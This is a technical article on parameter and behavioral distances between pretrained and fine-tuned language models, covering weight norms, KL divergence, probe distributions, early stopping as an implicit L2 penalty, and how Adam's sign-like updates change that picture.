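# Parameter distance and behavioral distance: measuring how far fine-tuning moves a model

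## Ways to measure how far fine-tuning moves a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of other data. It changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine which output the network computes for a given input. A parameter distance measures the size of the difference between the original weights and the fine-tuned ones. A behavioral distance measures how much the two models' outputs differ on the same inputs. These two kinds of distance can give very different results, and even two parameter distances can rank the same pair of fine-tuned models in opposite orders.

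Most of the evidence concerns language models. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning then continues training from the pretrained weights on narrower material, such as chemistry questions or worked mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes those that earn higher rewards more probable.

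The usual side effect of fine-tuning is forgetting, a loss of performance on tasks other than the one in training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks and counted any drop as forgetting. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) pretrained some of their models themselves, so they could also measure the rise in loss on held-out pretraining documents. Neither quantity is a distance, because a model can move without forgetting anything, for example by rewording every answer while still getting them all right.

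Early stopping means ending training before the loss on the training data has finished falling. Practitioners traditionally use it to prevent overfitting, by watching the loss on held-out examples and stopping when it no longer improves. It might also keep a model close to its pretrained behavior, on the reasoning that fewer steps move the model less, but that reasoning requires a definition of movement.

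### Distances between weights

Write $\theta_0$ for the pretrained weights, $\theta$ for the fine-tuned ones and $\Delta = \theta - \theta_0$ for the change. Three norms of $\Delta$ are common:

$$\|\Delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\Delta_i|, \qquad \|\Delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\Delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\Delta_i|.$$

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single weight. If fine-tuning moves a million weights by 0.001 each, the L1 distance is 1,000, the L2 distance is 1 and the L-infinity distance is 0.001. If it instead moves one weight by 1 and leaves the rest alone, all three distances equal 1. The L2 distance is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to tell them apart.

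Most weights in a language model sit in matrices, and two further norms apply to the change $\Delta W$ in one matrix. The Frobenius norm is the L2 norm of its entries. The spectral norm (also called the operator norm) is the most that the change can alter the layer's output per unit of input length:

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{ij} \Delta W_{ij}^2}, \qquad \|\Delta W\|_{op} = \max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\|\Delta W x\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

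A change that spreads over many directions can have a large Frobenius norm and a small spectral norm. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model, by reinforcement learning with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and with the newer Muon. Averaged over weight matrices, the Frobenius norm of the change was about three times as large with Muon as with AdamW (0.2178 versus 0.0735), while the spectral norm was about half as large (0.0083 versus 0.0174).

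Dividing the distance by the norm of the pretrained weights gives a relative distance, which can also reverse a ranking. The same work used AdamW to fine-tune two 1.2-billion-parameter models, one pretrained with AdamW and the other with Muon, each at its own best learning rate. The average Frobenius norm of the change was 0.0698 for the AdamW-pretrained model and 0.1508 for the Muon-pretrained model. As a share of the pretrained norm, the change was 0.140% for the first and 0.112% for the second, because the Muon-pretrained weights were much larger.

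Papers also differ in how they combine the norms of individual matrices, so a reported distance means little unless both the norm and the method of combining are given. Zhao and colleagues average the norms over matrices. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, take the square root of the sum of the squared Frobenius norms, which gives the L2 distance over all the weights they adapted. Their models use low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product is the change to a frozen weight matrix, and they rightly measure the product rather than the two factors.

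### Distances between outputs

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, treat a network as a function $f$ from inputs to output vectors and average the squared difference over inputs $x$ from a distribution $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\left[\,|f_{\theta}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)|^2\,\right].$$

This average is the function-space distance (Benjamin and colleagues take its square root when they want a distance in the strict sense). They computed it from the model's output probabilities. Using the raw scores behind those probabilities would give a different result, since adding 5 to every score changes the distance but not the probabilities. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) applies the same formula to fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

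Other behavioral distances assume that the output is a probability distribution, as it is for a language model choosing its next token. With $\pi_0$ for the base model and $\pi$ for the fine-tuned one, total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_0, \pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |\pi_0(v) - \pi(v)|.$$

It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models can assign to any one set of outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, averages the logarithm of the ratio of probabilities, and it has a direction:

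$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_v \pi_0(v)\log\frac{\pi_0(v)}{\pi(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_v \pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_0(v)}.$$

Forward KL averages over outputs the base model would produce, while reverse KL averages over outputs the fine-tuned model would produce. Both are measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

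Suppose a base model assigns probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to a vocabulary of three tokens, and fine-tuning changes them to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Forward KL is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0, or 0.2355 − 0.1386, which is about 0.097 nats. Reverse KL is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0, or about 0.109 nats. Total variation is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2. A user who always takes the most probable token would notice no change, because that is still the first token.

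Now let fine-tuning almost abolish the third token instead, and hand its probability to the first:

| Measure | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.799, 0.2, 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.097 | 0.368 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.109 | 0.101 |
| Total variation | 0.200 | 0.099 |
| Squared difference | 0.080 | 0.020 |

Total variation halves, but forward KL nearly quadruples because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. The base model produced the third token one time in ten, and the fine-tuned model produces it one time in a thousand. Forward KL weights the logarithm of that hundredfold ratio by 0.1, while reverse KL weights it by only 0.001, so the change adds very little to reverse KL. Reverse KL grows large when a fine-tuned model often produces something that its base almost never did.

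KL is useful in practice because it bounds total variation, which is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality. In the first example, the bound is 0.22 and the true value is 0.2. *TMS* (2026) uses the inequality to bound forgetting. If answers to a set of prompts receive scores between 0 and 1, the average score on those prompts cannot change by more than the bound. This requires the KL over the whole answer, and once that reaches 2 nats, the bound is uninformative because the average score cannot change by more than 1 anyway. The bound also applies only to the prompts used to measure the KL.

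### From one token to a whole answer

A language model defines probabilities over entire strings, and a sum over all possible strings has infinitely many terms. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, set out the usual way around this. The probability of a string is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum, and the KL over strings becomes an expected sum of next-token KLs. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ from the base model,

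$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. For reverse KL the answers come from the fine-tuned model.

Researchers report either this sum or its average per token, and the choice is not cosmetic. Davion and Rui measured reverse KL for 27 fine-tuned versions of one seven-billion-parameter model. One version, trained on logic puzzles, had the highest divergence per token in the study, 4.10 nats, but its answers ran to only 5 tokens and the total came to 20.6 nats. Another, trained on mathematics, averaged 0.09 nats per token and accumulated 40.4 nats over answers of about 553 tokens. Across all 27 the rank correlation between the two summaries was −0.148, which is to say that knowing one order tells a reader almost nothing about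 the other. (They followed each model's single most probable continuation, token by token, where the formula calls for random samples.)

The simplest way to estimate KL is to sample answers and average the logarithm of the probability ratio. This estimate is correct on average, but Amini and colleagues note that it varies a lot and can be negative, even though the true KL never is. They instead compute the exact KL over the vocabulary at each position of the sampled answers, and they prove that this never increases the variance.

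Rounding can also distort small KL values. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two near-lossless compressed copies, using 16-bit arithmetic and a standard library routine. The routine understated the mean KL by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other, and returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens. These copies were compressed, not fine-tuned, but the error was worst for the models closest to the original, and a model that stopped training early may well be close to its original too.

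### Activations, between the two

Another way to measure how far fine-tuning moves a model is to compare activations, the vectors that each layer computes on the way to an output, before and after fine-tuning. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys dozens of ways to compare activations and treats them separately from comparisons of outputs. Measuring an activation distance requires inputs, as a behavioral distance does, and access to the inside of the model, as a parameter distance does. If two models differ in their outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. However, models with different activations can still produce the same outputs.

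Many of the measures in the survey ignore the order of neurons, because that order is arbitrary in separately trained networks. A fine-tuned model keeps the neuron order of its base model, so it makes sense to take the plain L1 or L2 difference between their activation vectors. Shenfeld and colleagues computed both.

### The probe distribution

Most parameter distances can be computed from the two models' weights alone. A Fisher-weighted L2 distance also needs data, because its weighting comes from the Fisher matrix, a data-based estimate of how strongly the outputs depend on each weight. A behavioral distance is defined only for a chosen set of inputs, here called the probe distribution. For example, a model fine-tuned on chemistry may answer chemistry questions quite differently from its base but continue a news story almost identically. Its behavioral distance from the base would then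 be large on the chemistry questions and small on the news story, and neither value would be the single correct distance between the models.

Papers that report forward KL measure it on very different inputs. Shenfeld and colleagues used inputs from the new task, partly because a general-purpose model has too many old tasks to list. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) used the tasks that the model should retain. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) used fixed Wikipedia passages from WikiText-2. That paper teaches a language model new tokens for retrieving items, so it excludes those tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to measure change in ordinary language only.

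*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the KL between two models from the squared differences in the log-probabilities they assign to 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. A squared difference is the same in both directions, so the estimate is neither forward nor reverse KL. The median over 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models was 0.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.95 for random pairs from the same model family and 2.2 for random pairs across families. Other random samples from the Pile gave nearly the same values, but the study did not test text from a different domain.

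The content of the probe matters more than its size. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the function-space distance of a small image classifier to within a few percent. But a probe made up only of chemistry questions can't measure how fine-tuning changed a model's French, however many questions it contains. Klabunde and colleagues warn that close agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that models tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs.

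### What early stopping limits

Any rule for stopping early keeps one of these quantities below a limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the others stay small. The simplest rule is a step budget, which caps the number of training steps or the sum of their learning rates. Even the L2 distance depends on more than the length of training. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026) recorded it after every epoch (a full pass through the fine-tuning data) and found that it changed less when the pretraining data resembled the fine-tuning data.

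A rule can also limit behavior directly. *STABLE* (2025), a method for fine-tuning a model repeatedly, caps a chosen measure of forgetting, such as the average per-token KL divergence from the base model. A cap on KL allows any change to the weights that keeps the measured average within the limit, and it guarantees nothing about text not included in that average.

Late in pretraining, a model's weights can move away from a checkpoint much faster than its outputs do. Kishino and colleagues followed the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints, between steps 120,000 and 130,000. The squared L2 distance from the starting checkpoint grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the KL grew with about the 0.2 power of that number. Doubling the steps therefore doubled the squared weight distance but raised the KL by only about 15%. Fine-tuning on new data may not follow this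 pattern, because it trains the model to produce different outputs.

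## When stopping gradient descent early acts like a Euclidean penalty

The idea that fewer steps keep a model closer to its starting point has a narrow mathematical basis. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way down the slope of the loss. If the loss is simple enough, stopping after a fixed number of steps has roughly the same effect as training to completion with an added penalty on the squared L2 distance from the starting weights.

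### A steep direction and a flat one

Take a quadratic loss, whose graph is a bowl. The bowl has perpendicular axes, and gradient descent moves along each axis independently of the others, so it is enough to follow one axis at a time. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained position along the axis, $\theta^*$ the position with the lowest fine-tuning loss, and $h$ the curvature, or how quickly the slope steepens away from $\theta^*$. The loss is $\tfrac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^2$ and its slope is $h(\theta-\theta^*)$. A step with learning rate $r$ subtracts $r$ times the slope, so

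$$\theta_{k+1}-\theta^* = (1-rh)(\theta_k-\theta^*).$$

Every step multiplies the remaining distance by the same factor. After $t$ steps the weights have covered this fraction of the way to the optimum:

$$\frac{\theta_t-\theta_0}{\theta^*-\theta_0} = 1-(1-rh)^t.$$

Now suppose we add a penalty $\tfrac{a}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^2$ to the loss and train to completion. At the minimum, the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel, $h(\theta-\theta^*)+a(\theta-\theta_0)=0$, so training covers a fraction $h/(h+a)$ of the distance from $\theta_0$ to $\theta^*$.

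When $h$ is small, the first fraction is close to $rth$ and the second to $h/a$. They match if $a=1/(rt)$, so doubling either the number of steps or the learning rate corresponds to halving the penalty. With $r=0.1$ and $t=10$, the matching penalty is $a=1$:

| Curvature $h$ | Fraction covered in 10 steps | Fraction covered with penalty $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.651 | 0.500 |
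| 4 | 0.994 | 0.800 |

If the optimum lies one unit away along both a flat direction with curvature 0.1 and a steep direction with curvature 4, both methods barely move the parameters along the flat direction. Along the steep direction, early-stopped gradient descent nearly reaches the optimum, while the penalty leaves the parameters a fifth of the distance short. The total L2 distance moved is 0.999 with early stopping and 0.805 with the penalty.

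No other choice of $t$ or $a$ makes the two methods agree. Gradient descent would match the penalty's solution after about 3 steps in the steep direction but about 9.5 in the flat one. A penalty weak enough to let the steep direction cover 0.994 of its distance ($a \approx 0.024$) would let the flat direction cover 0.80, compared with 0.096 under early stopping.

The learning rate must also be low enough for the direction with the highest curvature. At $r=0.1$, any curvature above 20 makes each step overshoot the optimum and land farther from it than before. Ten steps at curvature 25 would leave the weights almost 58 times as far from the optimum as they began, so the weights can move far even in a short run.

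### The bound for least squares

Least squares regression fits a linear model by minimizing squared error, so its loss is exactly quadratic. Ridge regression adds an L2 penalty to this loss. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare ridge with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Time in this limit corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. They define risk as the expected squared distance between the fitted coefficients and the true ones, and prove that the risk of gradient flow at time $T$ is at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with penalty $1/T$, for every $T$.

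The theorem assumes fairly little about the data. The inputs are fixed but can take any values, and there may be more coefficients than examples. The targets must be a linear function of the inputs plus noise that has mean zero, has the same variance for every example and is uncorrelated between examples. Gradient flow starts at zero, but the result extends to pretrained weights through a change of variables, in which we subtract the starting model's predictions from the targets and fit the difference, starting from zero.

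The constant 1.69 comes from splitting the risk in each direction into two parts, the error from not going far enough and the error from fitting noise. The first is never larger for gradient flow than for ridge, because gradient flow always leaves less of the distance uncovered. The second can be larger, because gradient flow fits up to 1.2985 times as much of the noise as ridge. Risk measures squared error, so this part is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large as ridge's.

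Those intermediate inequalities are more useful than the theorem for keeping a model near its base, because the theorem bounds risk, which measures error on the new task. The inequalities imply that gradient flow moves at least as far as ridge in every direction, and at most 30% farther, so the same limits apply to the L2 distance from the starting point.

The bound of 1.69 also covers predictions on the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove it only on average, over true coefficients drawn with no preferred direction. In their simulations, the two methods' risks were much closer than the bound requires. With 500 examples and 1,000 coefficients, the largest ratio of risks was 1.22 when they matched training time to penalty strength, and 1.005 when they matched the L2 norms of the fitted coefficients. Matching by distance moved therefore worked better than matching by training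 time, even though the theory justifies matching by time in this case.

Whether ridge or early stopping does better, each at its best setting, depends on the problem. When the true coefficients have no preferred direction, ridge is optimal on average, and the best stopping time gives at most 1.22 times its risk. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) also finds that the best penalty can be nearly statistically efficient where the best stopping time cannot. However, *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that early-stopped gradient descent always stays within a constant factor of ridge, while on some problems even the best ridge penalty is worse than early stopping by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. These results are compatible because any advantage ridge has is limited to a constant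 factor. The two-direction example suggests that early stopping can win by fitting a steep direction almost completely while barely moving along the flat ones, where there may be little to learn but noise.

### The best time to stop

In *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024) derive the path of gradient descent for any starting point and any schedule of learning rates $r_1, r_2, \ldots$, where the fraction of the distance remaining along a direction with curvature $h$ is the product of the factors $1-r_ih$. When every $r_ih$ is small, this product depends almost entirely on the sum of the learning rates, so a step budget can sensibly cap that sum instead of the number of steps.

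Their analysis also gives a target for each direction. Suppose the distance to the true coefficients has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the noise has variance $\tau^2$ and there are $n$ examples. The remaining fraction that minimizes expected error is then

$$\frac{a}{h+a}, \qquad a=\frac{\tau^2}{n\sigma^2},$$

which is exactly what a ridge penalty of strength $a$ leaves. Early stopping has only one stopping time for all directions, so it has to compromise. With a constant and sufficiently low learning rate, some finite stopping time still beats running forever, as long as there is noise. Without noise there may be nothing to gain: Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, find that the best number of steps is infinite when all their tasks share the same true coefficients and the labels are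 exact.

This stopping time is best for the new task. More fine-tuning data lowers $a$ and makes the best stopping time later, regardless of how much the extra steps worsen performance on older tasks.

### How the optimizer shapes the penalty

Early stopping does correspond exactly to a quadratic penalty, provided that the penalty may differ between directions. Setting the two fractions equal and solving for $a$ gives

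$$a(h)=\frac{h(1-rh)^t}{1-(1-rh)^t}.$$

In the example, ten steps amount to a penalty of 0.946 on the flat direction and 0.024 on the steep one. Ali and colleagues prove this equivalence for a single regression. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends it to a sequence of regression tasks, where each run starts from the weights learned on the previous task. This is closer to fine-tuning, since the starting weights already contain learning worth keeping.

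They also replace the single learning rate with a matrix, which can assign a different rate to each direction. If the matrix has the same axes as the new task's loss, stopping after a given number of steps produces exactly the same weights as a generalized L2 penalty, which has a separate strength for each direction. The formula above gives these strengths, with each direction's own learning rate in place of $r$. Ordinary early stopping and an ordinary L2 penalty generally produce different weights, because one learning rate and one penalty strength can't satisfy the formula at every curvature.

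The learning rates thus determine the shape of the penalty. In the example, matching a uniform penalty of 1 in ten steps would take a learning rate of about 0.037 in the steep direction and 0.095 in the flat one. Sonthalia and colleagues show that a single step is enough if the rate along each direction is $1/(h+a)$, here 0.2 and 0.909. Using the same rate in every direction also imposes a penalty, but a weaker one in steep directions than in flat ones.

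A more thorough change to the update rule also changes the distance that early stopping limits. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, study mirror descent, a family of methods that replaces Euclidean distance with another measure of separation between weight vectors. For exponentiated gradient descent, one member of the family, that measure is a KL divergence between the weight vectors, not between the outputs of two models.

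Two further results on continual regression show when a uniform penalty and a step budget perform about equally well. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks that arrive in random order and that a single set of weights can solve perfectly. Both methods are tuned so that each of $k$ training rounds covers at most $1/\ln k$ of the distance along the steepest possible direction, about 22% for 100 rounds. They then have the same worst-case bound on average loss, which shrinks as $(\ln k)/k$, though they need not reach the same weights.

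Karpel and Soudry allow noisy labels and let the true coefficients vary randomly between tasks, but require random inputs with no preferred direction. With a fixed number of steps per task, the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tasks, and the resulting error approaches that of the best L2 penalty. Such small steps keep $rth$ small in every direction, and the two fractions are nearly equal when $rth$ is small. The best learning rate scaled the same way in a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits, but that experiment does not show that the weights end up where an L2 penalty would put them.

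### What the argument needs

The derivation requires a loss that is close to quadratic over the region that training crosses. Weaker versions survive for any convex loss whose slope changes at a bounded rate. Write $L$ for the loss and let $a=1/(rt)$ as before. With a sufficiently low learning rate, Paik and colleagues show that the stopped weights, scored by the loss plus a penalty of strength $a/2$, do at least as well as the best weights scored with a penalty of strength $2a$. Their main inequality also yields a direct limit on parameter distance, if one takes the starting weights as its reference point:

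$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|_2^2 \le 2rt\,\big[L(\theta_0)-L(\theta_t)\big].$$

In the two-direction example, this caps the L2 distance at 2.0, about twice the actual movement. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) finds that, for the same broad class of losses, the norms of the two solution paths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions by at most 45 degrees. For logistic regression with more weights than examples, however, the L2 distance between the paths can grow without limit in the worst case. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) finds that, over a sequence of tasks, early stopping and a weak L2 penalty lead to the same classifier when each task has a single example, but may not when tasks have more. The loss of a language model isn't convex in its weights, so none of these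 guarantees applies to it directly.

The steps must also be plain gradient steps, proportional to the slope, so that the weights move slowly along flat directions. Sign-like updates lose this effect because they move every weight by about the same amount. Computing the gradient from one example at a time also matters. Wu and colleagues construct regression problems on which this stochastic version does far better than gradient descent on the full data, even when the latter is stopped at the best time, but there are other problems on which the stochastic version does far worse.

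Finally, the run must start at the pretrained weights, because the implied penalty pulls the weights toward their values at the start of the run. If a developer fine-tunes a model five times in a row, each run stays near the previous run's result, but the distance from the original model can still grow.

Even when all these conditions hold, early stopping limits parameter distance, and $h$ is the curvature of the new task's loss alone. Suppose the pretrained weights minimize the loss on an older task, and that loss has curvature 100 along the direction that is flat for fine-tuning and 0.1 along the steep one. Ten steps move the weights by 0.096 in the flat direction, which raises the old loss by $\tfrac{100}{2}\times 0.096^2$, or about 0.46. They also move the weights by 0.994 in the steep direction, which raises the old loss by only 0.05. An explicit L2 penalty of 1 would hardly help, since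 it still allows a movement of 0.091 in the flat direction.

A penalty that prevents this needs information about the old tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues derive the best such penalty for regression tasks that share true coefficients and axes. The penalty weights each direction mainly by its total curvature across the earlier tasks, and tasks with more data count more. Early stopping can reproduce it, but only with learning rates calculated from the earlier tasks' data.

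## Why the equivalence fails for Adam

Gradient descent resembles a Euclidean penalty because it moves slowly wherever the loss is flat. But developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. A weight with a small gradient can therefore move about as fast as a weight with a large one.

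### Adam's first step

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting the Initial Steps in Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimization*, write step $t$ as

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-r\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\varepsilon}.$$

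The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, by default 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly the weight of old gradients decays in the averages. The small constant $\varepsilon$, often $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, and dividing by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ corrects for this.

On the first step, $m_1=(1-\beta_1)g$ and $v_1=(1-\beta_2)g^2$. The correction turns these into $g$ and $g^2$, so

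$$\theta_1-\theta_0=-r\,\frac{g}{|g|+\varepsilon}\approx -r\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The size of the gradient barely affects how far Adam moves a weight. With $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, a gradient of 0.001 moves its weight by 0.99999$r$, and one of 0.000001 moves its weight by 0.99$r$. Gradient descent would move the first weight a thousand times as far as the second.

Multiplying the whole loss by 100 also barely changes any of Adam's steps, because $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ grow by the same factor. Adam stopped after a given number of steps therefore ends up at practically the same weights as it would without the scaling. But if the loss is regularized by a penalty whose strength stays fixed, the same scaling moves the penalized solution farther from the starting weights.

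### What a step budget limits

If no step moves any weight by more than $r$, then after $T$ steps a model with $N$ weights satisfies

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|_\infty \le rT, \qquad \|\theta_T-\theta_0\|_2 \le rT\sqrt{N}.$$

When the learning rate varies, the sum of the learning rates replaces $rT$. The L2 distance reaches its limit only if every weight moves by the full amount on every step and never changes direction.

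For a model with 7 billion weights, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 83,700. At $r=10^{-5}$, one full sign step has an L2 length of about 0.84, and 100 aligned steps reach about 84, although no weight has moved by more than 0.001. In low-precision arithmetic, rounding can erase changes this small. The L2 limit rises with the square root of the number of weights, so with the same learning rate and number of steps, a model with 70 billion weights could move about 3.2 times as far.

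Real steps don't align this well. If each weight's gradients are noise with mean zero, independent across steps, the moves partly cancel, and 100 steps displace a typical weight by roughly $10r$ instead of $100r$, for an L2 distance of about 8. Two runs with the same step budget can therefore differ about tenfold in L2 distance, depending on how consistently the gradients point the same way.

With low-rank adapters, the limits apply to the entries of the two factor matrices, not to their product.

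### Steps larger than the learning rate

A single Adam step can exceed $r$. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) bounds the step size by $r\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1-\beta_2)}$ when $\beta_1\le\beta_2$, which is $10r$ with the default settings. Lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.95 reduces the bound to about $1.4r$, and setting $\beta_1=\beta_2$ reduces it to $r$.

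Adam takes large steps when a gradient grows suddenly, because $v$ responds more slowly than $m$. Suppose a weight's gradient is zero for thousands of steps and then jumps to a constant value. With the default settings, the weight moves by $3.2r$ on the first step with this gradient, and its steps peak at $6.6r$ on the twelfth. If the gradient instead returns to zero after one step, the weight still moves about $32r$ in total because of momentum. Something like this could happen to the input vector of a rare token that first appears late in fine-tuning.

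Such bursts matter less over a long run. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) prove a bound on Adam's average movement per step that holds for any sequence of gradients. When $\beta_1<\beta_2$, the bound can exceed the learning rate by an amount that depends on the logarithm of how much $v$ has changed. Fan and Szepesvári bound the total movement over an interval by the sum of the learning rates plus a term proportional to the first learning rate in the interval. This extra term requires bounded gradients but doesn't grow with the number of steps. The limit $rT$ is therefore a good guide to the L-infinity distance in a long run and a rougher one in a short run.

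### Equal movement along steep and flat directions

Take again the quadratic loss with curvature 0.1 along one axis and 4 along the other, and an optimum one unit away along each. Let each axis correspond to a single weight. Ten sign steps of 0.05 move both weights by 0.5:

| Method | Fraction covered, flat direction | Fraction covered, steep direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ten gradient steps, $r=0.1$ | 0.096 | 0.994 |
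| Euclidean penalty, $a=1$ | 0.091 | 0.800 |
| Ten sign steps, $r=0.05$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Ten sign steps, axes rotated by 45° | 0 | 0.707 |

Under a Euclidean penalty, the fraction of the distance covered, $h/(h+a)$, is the same for two different curvatures only if $a$ is zero, so that both directions reach the optimum, or infinite, so that neither moves. No single penalty strength can therefore cover half the distance in both directions, as the sign steps do. Matching them would require a strength of 0.1 in the flat direction and 4 in the steep one. Early-stopped gradient descent has the opposite pattern, with a weaker implied penalty in the steep direction.

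Running Adam itself gives nearly the same result. With default settings and a negligible $\varepsilon$, ten steps cover about 0.49 of the distance in each direction. The two fractions are exactly equal because higher curvature multiplies $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

Equal movement along both directions can harm older tasks. If an old task's loss has curvature 100 along the direction that is flat for fine-tuning, ten gradient steps raise that loss by 0.46 and ten sign steps raise it by 12.5. If that curvature is instead along the direction that is steep for fine-tuning, the gradient steps raise the loss by 49 and the sign steps still raise it by 12.5. Choosing the safer optimizer therefore requires some knowledge of the old task.

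In the last row of the table, the bowl is turned by 45 degrees relative to the weights, so each axis is a mixture of both weights. The steep direction now determines the signs of both gradients, so the sign steps move only along it. The L2 and L-infinity distances are still 0.707 and 0.5, but the model has learned something different. Unlike the sign steps, gradient descent and the Euclidean penalty would cover the same fractions at any angle.

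Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, measure alignment by dividing the sum of the absolute values on the curvature matrix's diagonal by the sum over all its entries' absolute values. This ratio is 1 for perfect alignment and averages about $1.57/N$ for a random orientation of $N$ weights. They cite measurements between 0.1 and 0.6 in simple neural networks, far above the random average, but regard the evidence as inconclusive. In their simulations with 100 weights, sign steps clearly beat gradient steps when the curvatures were very unequal and the axes were aligned. When they rotated the axes at random, the two methods performed about equally.

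### Steepest descent under other norms

Sign descent is also a form of steepest descent, but it measures the length of a step differently. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, choose each update $\Delta$ by minimizing

$$g^\top\Delta+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The first term is the predicted change in the loss, and the second charges for the length of the step. With the L2 norm, the best update is $-g/\lambda$, which is gradient descent. With the L-infinity norm, the cost depends only on the weight that moves most, so every other weight can move just as far at no extra cost. The best update is then

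$$\Delta=-\frac{\|g\|_1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

Adam without its running averages follows this direction but replaces the factor $\|g\|_1/\lambda$ with the learning rate. Its sign steps therefore don't shrink with the gradient, and at a constant learning rate they keep jumping back and forth around the optimum.

The same construction applies to whole matrices. The gradient of a weight matrix has a singular value decomposition $G=U\Sigma V^\top$, in which $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. Under the spectral norm, the best update is a multiple of $-UV^\top$, which keeps the directions and makes all their strengths equal. Muon approximately applies this operation to a running average of gradients. Bernstein and Newhouse derive the same update for Shampoo, an earlier matrix optimizer, without its running sums.

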